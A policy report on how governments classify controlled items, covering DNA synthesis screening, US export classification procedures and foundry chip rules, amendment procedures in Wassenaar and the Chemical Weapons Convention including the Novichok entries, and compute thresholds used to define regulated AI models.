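The White House replaced the framework on 5 November 2026. Under the new policy, recipients of federal money for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy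 takes full effect in October 2027.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, will maintain a list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, so in effect a sequence will be of concern if either one identifies it. This is less ambitious than a general standard of function, but software can apply it. A licensing officer can read the research on one gene, but a supplier needs a decision on every order, so somebody has to settle the hard questions about function beforehand.

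The 50-nucleotide threshold determines which orders a supplier must screen, but it does not measure whether a sequence is dangerous. DNA has four kinds of nucleotide, so a strand of 50 can take 4^50 forms, or about 1.3 × 10^30. If sequences were random, the chance of finding a particular one in a database of ten trillion nucleotides would be about 1 in 10^17, so exact matches of this length are almost never accidents. They usually occur because two organisms share an ancestor, and related organisms share many harmless genes. Lowering the threshold from 200 to 50 nucleotides brings in more orders but also more harmless matches, which somebody has to review.

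*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in *Science*, reports that biologists who welcomed the policy also criticised it. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found some key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and only to newly made synthesizers, and that laboratories can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

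The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories and companies are exempt. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier, and two bipartisan bills are pending. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would cover all suppliers selling to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests. Signatories of a June 2026 open letter calling for such a law included makers of synthetic DNA and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

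Other governments may follow the American definition, whether or not they negotiate a common one. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares initiatives in the UK, the EU and New Zealand and argues that American conditions for market access could spread screening worldwide through commercial pressure. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons already cover synthetic DNA and oblige their parties to adopt screening. Even if governments accepted that argument, they would still have to agree on which sequences to look for.

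## Who decides when an item lies close to the line?

For most goods the exporter decides, which is called self-classification. A machine-tool maker compares its test results with entry 2B001 and, if it concludes that a machine is outside the entry, ships it without asking anybody. If the maker has misread the entry, it has exported without a licence, and BIS can fine it even for an honest mistake.

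Governments cannot examine every shipment, so they rely on exporters to ask about doubtful cases. Officials therefore do not see the cases in which an exporter misreads an entry on the control list but is confident enough not to ask.

### Asking the Commerce Department

An exporter that wants a ruling can file a classification request with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A request covers at most six items and must include specifications detailed enough for officials to classify them. The exporter must also propose an ECCN and justify it from the parameters in the entry, or explain which ambiguity prevented it from choosing one. BIS then confirms the proposed ECCN, assigns one itself, or puts the item in EAR99, the residual class. It has 14 calendar days to answer, according to its *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions*. An exporter can also request an advisory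 opinion, for instance on whether BIS is likely to license a sale to a particular buyer. An opinion takes up to 30 days, and a favourable one does not oblige BIS to grant the licence.

Other agencies help decide some requests. An official at Fort Meade, the Maryland base that houses the National Security Agency, reviews those on encryption. If a maker slightly reshapes a part that is also used in ordinary products and wants confirmation that the change is too small to make the part "specially designed", the Commerce, State and Defense Departments must all agree, so one objection keeps the part under control. An exporter who disputes a ruling by the Bureau of Industry and Security can appeal to the Under Secretary who runs the bureau. Under the bureau's appeal rules, the Under Secretary may reject the recommendation of the person who hears the case.

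For a time the procedure also covered AI models. The January 2025 control on model weights exempted any model trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the most advanced published model, judged by an average of widely used benchmarks. Developers could ask BIS to confirm that their model qualified, but they would have had to estimate the training compute of a hypothetical model, which is harder than measuring a machine. These requests became unnecessary when BIS rescinded the control.

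A BIS ruling settles only where an item belongs on the Commerce Department's own list. BIS assumes that the exporter has already checked that no other agency controls the item. The most important of these agencies is the State Department, which licenses the military items on the US Munitions List. BIS (2010) stated this limit and applied it to rulings it had already issued, so a company with an old BIS ruling could still be exporting a munition without the right licence.

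### Asking the State Department

A company unsure which department controls its product can ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination. Any person may apply (State Department, 2026), without first registering as an arms exporter (eCFR, *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*). The department consults Defense and Commerce, and sometimes other agencies and industry. Officials weigh the item's form, fit, function and performance, and the history of its design, development and use. They can also control an item that gives a "critical military or intelligence advantage". When they do, they consider how other countries control such items, including through the Wassenaar Arrangement.

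The applicant gets a preliminary response within 10 working days. The rule sets no deadline for the final one, though after 45 days the applicant can ask the department to speed up. An unsuccessful applicant can appeal to a Deputy Assistant Secretary, who must answer within 30 days, and then to the Assistant Secretary, for whom the rule sets no time limit.

Companies can use the same procedure to argue that an item should leave the Munitions List, but the department must give Congress at least 30 days' notice before removing anything (eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction*). The determination only identifies which department licenses the item and does not itself permit export (BIS's *What is a Commodity Jurisdiction request*). PolicyRisk's *State Dept. Asks Feedback on Export Product Reviews* (2026), a summary of a government notice, gives only about 300 applicants, each spending about four hours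 on the form.

### A book and a floppy disk

In early 1994 Phil Karn, an American engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, Bruce Schneier's textbook, which includes printed source code for several ciphers. Encryption software was then on the Munitions List. The department replied that it had no jurisdiction over the book because its rules did not cover published information. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same source code.

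In May 1994 the department ruled that the disk was a defence article. It pointed out that the disk held each program in a separate file, which a user could easily turn into working software. Somebody working from the book would have to type in the code and correct the mistakes, but this would take only a few days, and a foreign government that wanted the ciphers could certainly have paid someone to do it.

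Karn lost both steps of the appeal, the second in June 1995, more than a year after the ruling. He then sued, and in March 1996 a federal judge, Charles Richey, dismissed the case. The arms export statute bars courts from reviewing a decision to put an item on the Munitions List, so Richey did not consider whether the department had classified the disk correctly. He considered and rejected Karn's argument that the decision violated his freedom of speech.

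While Karn was appealing that judgment, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. In January 1997 the appeals court sent the case back for the lower court to consider the change. Commerce kept State's distinction between printed and electronic code until January 2000, when it let exporters send publicly available source code abroad without a licence. Karn could then export his disk, six years after he first asked, but no court had decided whether the original classification was right.

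### Britain, Germany and conflicting answers

Karn first had to find out which department's list applied. That question hardly arises in Britain or Germany, because each has a single office that licenses both military and dual-use goods. Britain's Export Control Joint Unit advises exporters on classification but leaves them responsible for the result. Germany's BAFA can issue an *Auskunft zur Güterliste*, which is an opinion on whether a product is on the control lists, or a *Nullbescheid*, which confirms that a particular planned export needs no licence. The *Nullbescheid* protects an exporter better, because a product that is not on any list can still need a licence depending on who buys it.

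None of the informal regimes has a tribunal to overrule a national classification. If Germany considers a machine controlled and Britain does not, a German exporter needs a licence and a British competitor does not. The EU has a single control list, but the authority of the exporter's own country still decides whether an item is on it. National officials can raise a disagreement in a coordination group that the Commission chairs, but the group does not decide individual cases.

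When two countries' rules apply to the same shipment, the stricter classification prevails in practice. American rules cover many AI chips made abroad with American technology. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), such a chip stays under those rules even after a foreign company builds it into its own server. A company in another country may therefore need a licence from Washington even if its own government has no objection to the sale.

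### Letters to one company

All these procedures start with a question from an exporter. BIS can also act on its own by telling a company, in an is-informed letter, that it needs a licence for certain exports because of the risk of a forbidden use. The item does not have to be on a list. European authorities can do much the same under their catch-all controls.

BIS rarely used such letters before 2022, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's newsletter *Trade Matters* (2022). On 26 August 2022, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to send its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia. The requirement also covered complete systems containing the chips, according to Nvidia's filing to the US financial regulator, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival,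 received a similar notice at about the same time.

BIS gave the risk of military use in the two countries as its reason, but it based the requirement on the product, not the customer. ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reports that the requirement also applied to any future Nvidia chip that at least equalled the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Because BIS used an existing chip as the yardstick, it did not have to settle a formula first. Six weeks later it published the first version of 3A090, which used the same two properties and applied to the whole industry.

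BIS can issue a letter quickly because it does not have to draft for every case, but the letter can be poorly drafted as a result. This one put about $400 million of Nvidia's expected sales at risk in one quarter and also affected the company's work on the H100. On 1 September, a day after disclosing the letter, Nvidia announced that the government had authorised the exports it needed to finish developing that chip (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022)). The government also allowed Nvidia to support American users of the A100 until March 2023 and to fill orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023.

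The public learned of the letter because Nvidia had to inform its shareholders. A private company might have said nothing, and a rival that had not received a letter could have kept selling an equivalent chip until BIS published the general rule. BIS has nevertheless continued to use such letters. It used one for AI models in June 2026, and its November 2026 rule on data centres lets it notify parties either individually or by amending the regulations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

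### Chips that count as controlled until somebody vouches for them

Self-classification works badly when the company shipping an item does not know what the item can do. A foundry, for example, makes chips designed by other companies and learns a chip's TPP and performance density mainly from the designer. A designer working for a forbidden customer has a strong incentive to understate both figures.

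BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why foundries had trouble checking a chip's performance. Their contracts may forbid them to analyse a customer's design file, and performance is hard to work out from the file even when they can. Since 2023 BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits in 3A090. A customer could also order chips with just under 50 billion transistors and have a separate packaging company combine them into a faster product.

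BIS therefore looked for facts that a foundry can check. One is the node, or generation of manufacturing process, which the foundry always knows. The other is the transistor count, which it can confirm with the company that packages the chip. Since January 2025 foundries and packagers have had to presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, falls under 3A090.a and needs a licence for every destination, as the law firm WSGR describes. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* sets out ways to overcome the presumption. BIS narrowed them in November 2026, as the example of a designer in Singapore shows:

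| Who vouches for the chip | What they must attest | Open to a designer in Singapore since November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A designer that BIS has approved or that qualifies as "authorised" | TPP and performance density are below the limits in 3A090.a | Only if BIS has approved it |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | The finished chip has fewer transistors than the limit, normally 30 billion | No |
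| A packaging company on BIS's approved list | The same | No |

Transistors are counted across the finished package, so two pieces of 20 billion transistors each count as 40 billion. BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla, and 24 packagers. Authorised designers must have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, and no parent company in Macau or an embargoed country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which it reports to BIS every quarter.

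The November rule closed the second and third routes to designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, any of a long list of countries. The list includes China and Russia, and BIS added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a Korean trade-press article, describes the scheme BIS wanted to stop, in which Chinese investors set up a company in South-East Asia that splits an AI chip into pieces below the transistor limit and orders them from a foundry in South Korea or Taiwan. According to the article, mainly smaller designers without BIS approval used the two routes.

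Suppose a start-up in Singapore designs a security-camera chip with 8 billion transistors and orders it on a 12-nanometre process. Until November 2026 the foundry could package the chip, attest to the transistor count and ship it. Now, even though nobody doubts the count, the foundry needs a licence wherever the chips are going, unless BIS approves the start-up. Laboratory evidence can rebut BIS's presumption about a gene, but here only the company's status matters. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify as authorised either, and expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved.

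After 31 December 2026, only designers that have applied for full approval will count as authorised, and their status lapses 180 days after they apply. The deadline was originally 13 April 2026, but BIS postponed it, partly to give itself more time to process applications (BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026)). If BIS has not decided on a German designer's application when the 180 days run out, the foundry can clear that designer's chips only by counting transistors, and a slow chip with 45 billion transistors will need a licence.

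## How are the numbers and the lists changed?

BIS could narrow its rules for foundries in November 2026 without asking any other government, but changing a threshold on a shared list, or adding a chemical to it, requires a procedure that all the participating states have accepted. These procedures differ mainly in what happens when one state objects.

### A year in Vienna

The Wassenaar Arrangement's lists change about once a year. Member governments propose new entries, different thresholds or deletions, and their technical officials examine the proposals in the Experts Group. The results go to the plenary, the Arrangement's governing body, which normally meets in December and decides by consensus. Each government then writes the changes into its own law.

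In December 2024 the plenary added sub-orbital spacecraft to the Munitions List and added technology for making the metal powders used in high-performance 3D printing to the dual-use list, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). A year later the members deleted entries for certain temperature sensors and underwater cameras and lights because they decided these no longer had any military significance, the Wassenaar Arrangement reported.

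These statements leave out the figures, which appear only when governments publish their laws. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) sets out the EU's version, which took effect on 20 November 2026. The limit for rechargeable battery cells rose from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. For single-mode industrial lasers, which produce a very clean beam, the general limit rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts (kW). But the members kept a limit of 500 watts for lasers with a bandwidth below 40 gigahertz, and added one of 1.5 kW for bandwidths of 40 to 100 gigahertz. A 1.8 kW laser used to need a licence whatever its bandwidth. It now needs none if its bandwidth is 200 gigahertz, but still needs one at 60 gigahertz. The limits are probably lower for narrow-band lasers because their beams are easier to combine into a single powerful one, as some laser weapons do.

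The EU took eleven and a half months to enact the 2025 decisions, about as long as it had taken a year earlier. The plenary ended on 4 December 2025, and the European Commission adopted the new list more than nine months later, on 14 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then had two months to object.

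The cycle also depends on members being able to meet. COVID prevented any plenary between 2019 and the end of November 2022, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026, and no outcome was public by 4 December.

Consensus also makes mistakes slow to correct. The members took four years to narrow the intrusion-software controls they had agreed in 2013. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) described the talks as glacial. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in software flaws, took part, so the governments did bring in someone who knew the work that the controls had accidentally covered.

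### Russia's veto and the EU's 500 series

Russia is a member of Wassenaar, so it can block controls that other members want partly because of Russia. In January 2024 the European Commission cited reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. The members negotiate in private, so outsiders can't easily check which entries Russia opposed or whether any other member opposed them too. The deadlock is only partial, since the members changed the lists at both the 2024 and 2025 plenaries.

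This was also a legal problem for the EU, because the Commission may amend the EU list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted under the international regimes or in treaties. An item that Russia blocked in Vienna therefore stayed off the EU list too, even if every EU government wanted to control it.

The Commission proposed a way round this. The member states would confirm that they had accepted commitments on the blocked items, and the Commission would then add those items to the EU list. The states did so on 23 May 2025, and the entries, numbered in the 500s, took effect that November. They covered quantum computers and chips with a TPP of at least 6,000, among other things. On 15 April 2026 the member states notified the Commission of further commitments, which became law seven months later. The additions include:

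- chips designed for data centres with a TPP from 1,600 to under 6,000 and a performance density of at least 5.92;
- several kinds of equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method of printing the finest patterns on chips;
- machines that clean single silicon wafers;
- equipment for making silicon carbide fibres.

The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* describes these as commitments that the member states accepted "within the Wassenaar Arrangement", which is generous because Wassenaar as a whole never adopted them. But 26 of its 42 members are EU states (all but Cyprus), and the informal arrangement doesn't stop them from controlling more than it requires.

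The veto also did not help Russian buyers. With some exceptions, EU sanctions ban the sale to Russia of items on the EU dual-use list, so each new 500-series entry extends the ban.

Other governments have also acted outside Wassenaar. The United States wrote its own chip entry, 3A090, and Norway, which is outside the EU, copies the EU list into its own regulations. 3A090 and the EU entry share a TPP threshold of 1,600 and a density threshold of 5.92, but the higher TPP threshold is 4,800 in the United States and 6,000 in the EU. 3A090 therefore covers a data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 on 1,000 mm² of silicon, but the EU entry does not, because the chip's density is 5, below the 5.92 threshold.

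### How the CWC treats silence as consent

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has two ways of changing its text. One is an ordinary amendment under *Article XV*, which needs a special conference that meets only if a third of the parties ask for it. More than half of all parties must vote in favour and none against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect. With 193 parties, that means at least 97 votes in favour and as many ratifications.

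The schedules of chemicals would never change under such a rule. Paragraphs 4 and 5 therefore provide a simplified procedure for administrative and technical changes to the annexes, and all changes to the schedules go through it. (The annex's rules on challenge inspections are among the few parts that parties cannot change this way.) It works as follows:

1. A party sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who passes it to all parties.
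2. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate what the change would do to the treaty and its operation.
3. The Executive Council, a smaller body of elected states, has 90 days to recommend adoption or rejection.
4. The parties have 90 days after receiving the recommendation to object. If nobody does, it becomes final.
5. If any party objects, the Conference of the States Parties, which meets every year, decides at its next session.
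6. The Director-General notifies the parties of an approved change, which takes effect 180 days later unless the Council or the Conference sets another period.

A party that does nothing is counted as agreeing, and an objection delays the change but does not defeat it. The Conference tries to reach consensus on such matters, but if it fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. An approved change binds every party, including those that opposed it.

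### The Novichok entries

The parties have used this procedure once to add chemicals, after the Salisbury poisoning of March 2018. Western governments had known about the Novichok agents by the 1990s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that these governments kept the agents out of the treaty negotiations because listing them publicly might have exposed intelligence sources and drawn attention to a new class of nerve agent. Those reasons weakened in 2009, when Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published the agents' structures in a book.

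Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two of his families of agents to Schedule 1(A) on 16 October 2018 (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). Russia made a rival proposal on 30 November. The OPCW did not publish the details of Russia's proposal, which became public when BIS asked American companies how the additions would affect them.

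The two proposals only partly overlapped. Amidines and guanidines, which distinguish the Novichok families, are small nitrogen-containing groups attached to the core of the molecule.

| Chemicals | Western proposal | Russian proposal | Result in Schedule 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Novichok families with amidine branches | Both families | A small part of each | Both families (entries 13 and 14) |
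| One Novichok agent with a guanidine branch | No | Yes | Entry 15 |
| Two families of carbamates, nerve agents that the United States researched but never turned into weapons | No | Yes | Entry 16 |
| A group that some sources describe as alternative Novichok structures | No | Yes, until September 2019 | None |

The Executive Council recommended the Western proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019, 90 days after it was submitted. In February it declined to recommend the Russian proposal because members disagreed about whether the last group in the table met the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia formally objected to the Western proposal on 10 April, a few days before the recommendation would have become final. *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019) reports that Russia called the Western proposal "clearly substandard" scientifically and wanted the Conference to consider the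 two proposals as a package.

The Western sponsors refused to merge the texts and insisted on separate decisions. The OPCW's staff had concluded that the disputed group did not belong in Schedule 1, and Russia dropped the group in September. The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The Conference could not agree on a budget that day, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). The Director-General notified the parties on 10 December, and the new entries took effect 180 days later, on 7 June 2020.

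The Western text took effect 600 days after it was proposed. Without Russia's objection, the recommendation would have become final in mid-April 2019 and taken effect around October, after about 360 days. The objection therefore delayed it by about eight months, and in the negotiations that followed, Russia secured two entries that the Council had not recommended. The possibility of a vote probably helped bring both sides to a compromise, since Russia could not have counted on a third of the parties to block the Western text.

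The 180 days' notice before an amendment takes effect can also help a state with something to hide. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that a party does not have to declare a facility that it dismantles before the new entries take effect. Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the agents were developed, though this does not show why Russia objected.

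The compromise left gaps because entry 15 names one chemical and not the guanidine family it belongs to, so a chemist can make a close relative that is on no schedule. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz recommended adding the whole family and a related one. The unlisted agent that poisoned Alexei Navalny that August appears to have been a guanidine of this type.

No schedule change seems to have followed. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* lists the budget, elections and the annual implementation report among the business of the Conference that met from 23 to 27 November 2026, and mentions no new chemicals. Britain told that Conference that Navalny had very probably been killed in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin that is also unlisted. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* contains no request to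 add it to the schedules. Britain did welcome an Executive Council decision to strengthen the OPCW's ability to analyse biological toxins, which helps investigators whether or not a toxin is listed.

### The other regimes compared

The other three regimes also decide by consensus. In the MTCR, technical experts from the partner governments meet to prepare changes to the Annex, and all 35 partners must accept them. The EU's 2026 update included decisions from Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the NSG but none from the MTCR, so the MTCR Annex has apparently not changed since March 2024.

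The Australia Group can move faster because it also meets between its annual plenaries and Russia is not a member. In 2026 it met in Prague in January and held its plenary in Paris in June. It names Russia among the countries whose chemical and biological activities concern it. The group recently tightened its control on DNA synthesizers by lowering the strand-length threshold from 1,500 nucleotides to 500 and dropping the condition on error rate. The EU enacted this change in November 2026.

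| Rules | Who proposes | Who decides | Time taken | What blocks a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar lists | Any member | All 42 members | One plenary a year, then about 11 months to reach EU law | One member |
| MTCR Annex | Any partner | All 35 partners | No set limit; 20 months from the March 2024 Annex to EU law | One partner |
| NSG lists | Any member | All 48 members | No set limit; 16 months from the July 2024 list to EU law | One member |
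| Australia Group lists | Any member | All 42 countries and the EU | Two meetings a year | One member |
| CWC schedules | Any party | All parties by not objecting, or the Conference | About a year unopposed; 600 days for the Novichok agents | An unchallenged recommendation to reject, or more than a third of the votes at the Conference |
| CWC articles | Any party | A special conference, then ratification | No set limit | One vote against, or one missing ratification |
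| EU 500 series | EU member states, by accepting commitments | The European Commission | Six to seven months from commitment to law | An objection from the Parliament or the Council |

### Speed and consent

Wassenaar could break its deadlock by letting a large majority decide, as the CWC does, but an outvoted member could then decline to control the item, because Wassenaar has no legal force. The CWC can bind a state that loses a vote because all its parties accepted that rule when they joined. Under consensus, every government has agreed to enforce what is on the list, so an exporter who loses a sale because of the list is less likely to lose it to a competitor in another member state.

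Export controls most need the consent of states that can supply the item. Russia's refusal to control lithography equipment only slightly weakens the EU's controls, because no Russian company could sell a Chinese chipmaker the most advanced machines. Japan's refusal would weaken them much more, since Japanese companies make some of the equipment that the EU now controls. Wassenaar's rule gives both governments the same veto. The EU's response was reasonable for chips and chipmaking tools, but it would be a poor way to control something that Russia makes well, such as missile engines.

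However, when governments go ahead in small groups, each one that writes its own entry can choose its own number, and a company then has to classify the same chip under several definitions. China, which is outside Wassenaar, can also more easily describe a control as a trade measure by rivals if only some Wassenaar members adopted it than if Russia accepted it too.

Small groups can correct their lists quickly. In 2025 the EU controlled quantum computers and the technology for developing, producing or using them. A year later it dropped the general control on that technology but kept the controls on the computers and on the technology for their main components, such as qubit devices. In Wassenaar, any one member could have blocked the comparable correction to the intrusion-software entries.

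## How do governments define a covered AI model today?

None of the four informal regimes appears to list AI models, so governments that want to regulate these models have written their own definitions. Most of these definitions are based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The United States has also set up a secret test of hacking ability and, for 18 days in June 2026, controlled two models by name.

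### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must test these models, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

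That standard moves with every new release and would be hard to apply on its own, so the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. At peak speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would do that much arithmetic in about 12 days. The total includes the computation used for later fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

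A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may then argue that the model's particular characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. For example, a company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that turned out mediocre could submit the model's poor test results, and the Commission would accept or reject the argument. The company has to supply the evidence, as it does under the American presumption about genes.

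The Commission can also designate a model that is below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific advisers. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it has to consider:

- the number of parameters, which are mostly the model's weights;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations;
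- the model's reach in the EU, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

Only the benchmark results measure capability directly. The last two criteria don't measure how advanced a model is, and they work in the opposite direction from Wassenaar's exemption for mass-market encryption. Under the AI Act, having many customers can make a model covered, because a fault in a widely used model would affect many people at once.

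The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, although the Parliament and the Council can object. It needs this power because 10^25 FLOP of compute gets cheaper every year.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning. Ten thousand H100s running at peak speed would take about 117 days to perform that many operations. Developers cannot rebut the classification, and no official can designate a model below the threshold.

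The law applies a separate revenue test to the company. Every developer of a frontier model must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish a full safety framework. The test exempts small companies from this last requirement, but revenue doesn't indicate how dangerous a model is, since a well-funded start-up with few sales could train the same model as a large company.

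New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill covered models that required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute, so a threshold on operations alone would miss it. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

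Unlike BIS's TPP, none of these thresholds accounts for the bit length of the numbers being processed. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much toward the 10^26 threshold as one on 32-bit numbers.

### The American control on model weights

The United States also used 10^26 operations, for a time, to define an item on its dual-use list. On 13 January 2025, BIS announced controls on the weights of "certain closed" AI models (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations (Faegre Drinker, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*).

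Developers can train a model anywhere, so BIS had to write rules about geography as well as size. The unofficial copy of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) shows how it did this:

- Weights produced abroad were covered if the data centre that produced them used controlled American chips.
- Foreign-made weights included versions that somebody had fine-tuned or compressed.
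- Companies based in a group of friendly countries could receive weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met set security standards.
- American cloud providers had to ask certain foreign customers training a covered model whether they meant to export it, because helping with an unlicensed export could put the provider in breach too.

The rule on foreign-made weights was so broad that a company in Singapore training a model there on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send its own weights to Japan, unless an exception applied.

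BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce these regulations, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight confirms that BIS deleted both ECCN 4E091 and the rule on foreign-made weights when it rescinded the regulations in November 2026. There is therefore no record of how exporters would have counted operations, or of a dispute over a model near the threshold.

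Models still matter under the November rule, but only as a reason to control chips. Holland & Knight explains that, under the rule's preamble, exporters must also consider a data centre's non-Chinese customers. If such a customer trains "SI" models for a Chinese company, or provides them to one, its use of the data centre can count toward the licence threshold.

A presidential order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "AI". For now, SI has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in the existing statute, according to The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026). The term therefore sets no capability threshold, and a simple spam filter can qualify. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition.

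### Compute limits in proposed treaties

People who want an international treaty on AI mostly use the same measure, but they attach prohibitions to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, proposed caps in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, first in national law and then by international agreement.

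| Text | Threshold | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notification, testing, incident reports | In force, rebuttable |
| California's law | More than 10^26 operations | Publication and incident reports | In force |
| ECCN 4E091 | More than 10^26 operations, closed weights | Export licence | Removed, never enforced |
| MIRI draft | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Training allowed under monitoring | Proposal |
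| MIRI draft | More than 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model | Forbidden | Proposal |
| Aguirre | More than 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 a second in running a model | Forbidden | Proposal |

Aguirre's limit on training compute is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's limit would have forbidden it, while Aguirre's would have allowed a model trained with 50 times as much. MIRI sets its limit well below the compute used for today's models because it expects better training methods to get more out of the same compute. Aguirre wants to allow existing systems but prevent the next steps beyond them.

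Both proposals also limit hardware, which is easier to detect than a training run. MIRI's draft would require owners to keep any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at peak speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a cluster too small to require monitoring could hardly break the ban. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 operations a second is roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. A developer running at that speed would reach Aguirre's training cap in about 116 days.

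### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

California's law uses a compute threshold only to decide which developers are covered. Each large developer must then define and publish its own criteria for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe.

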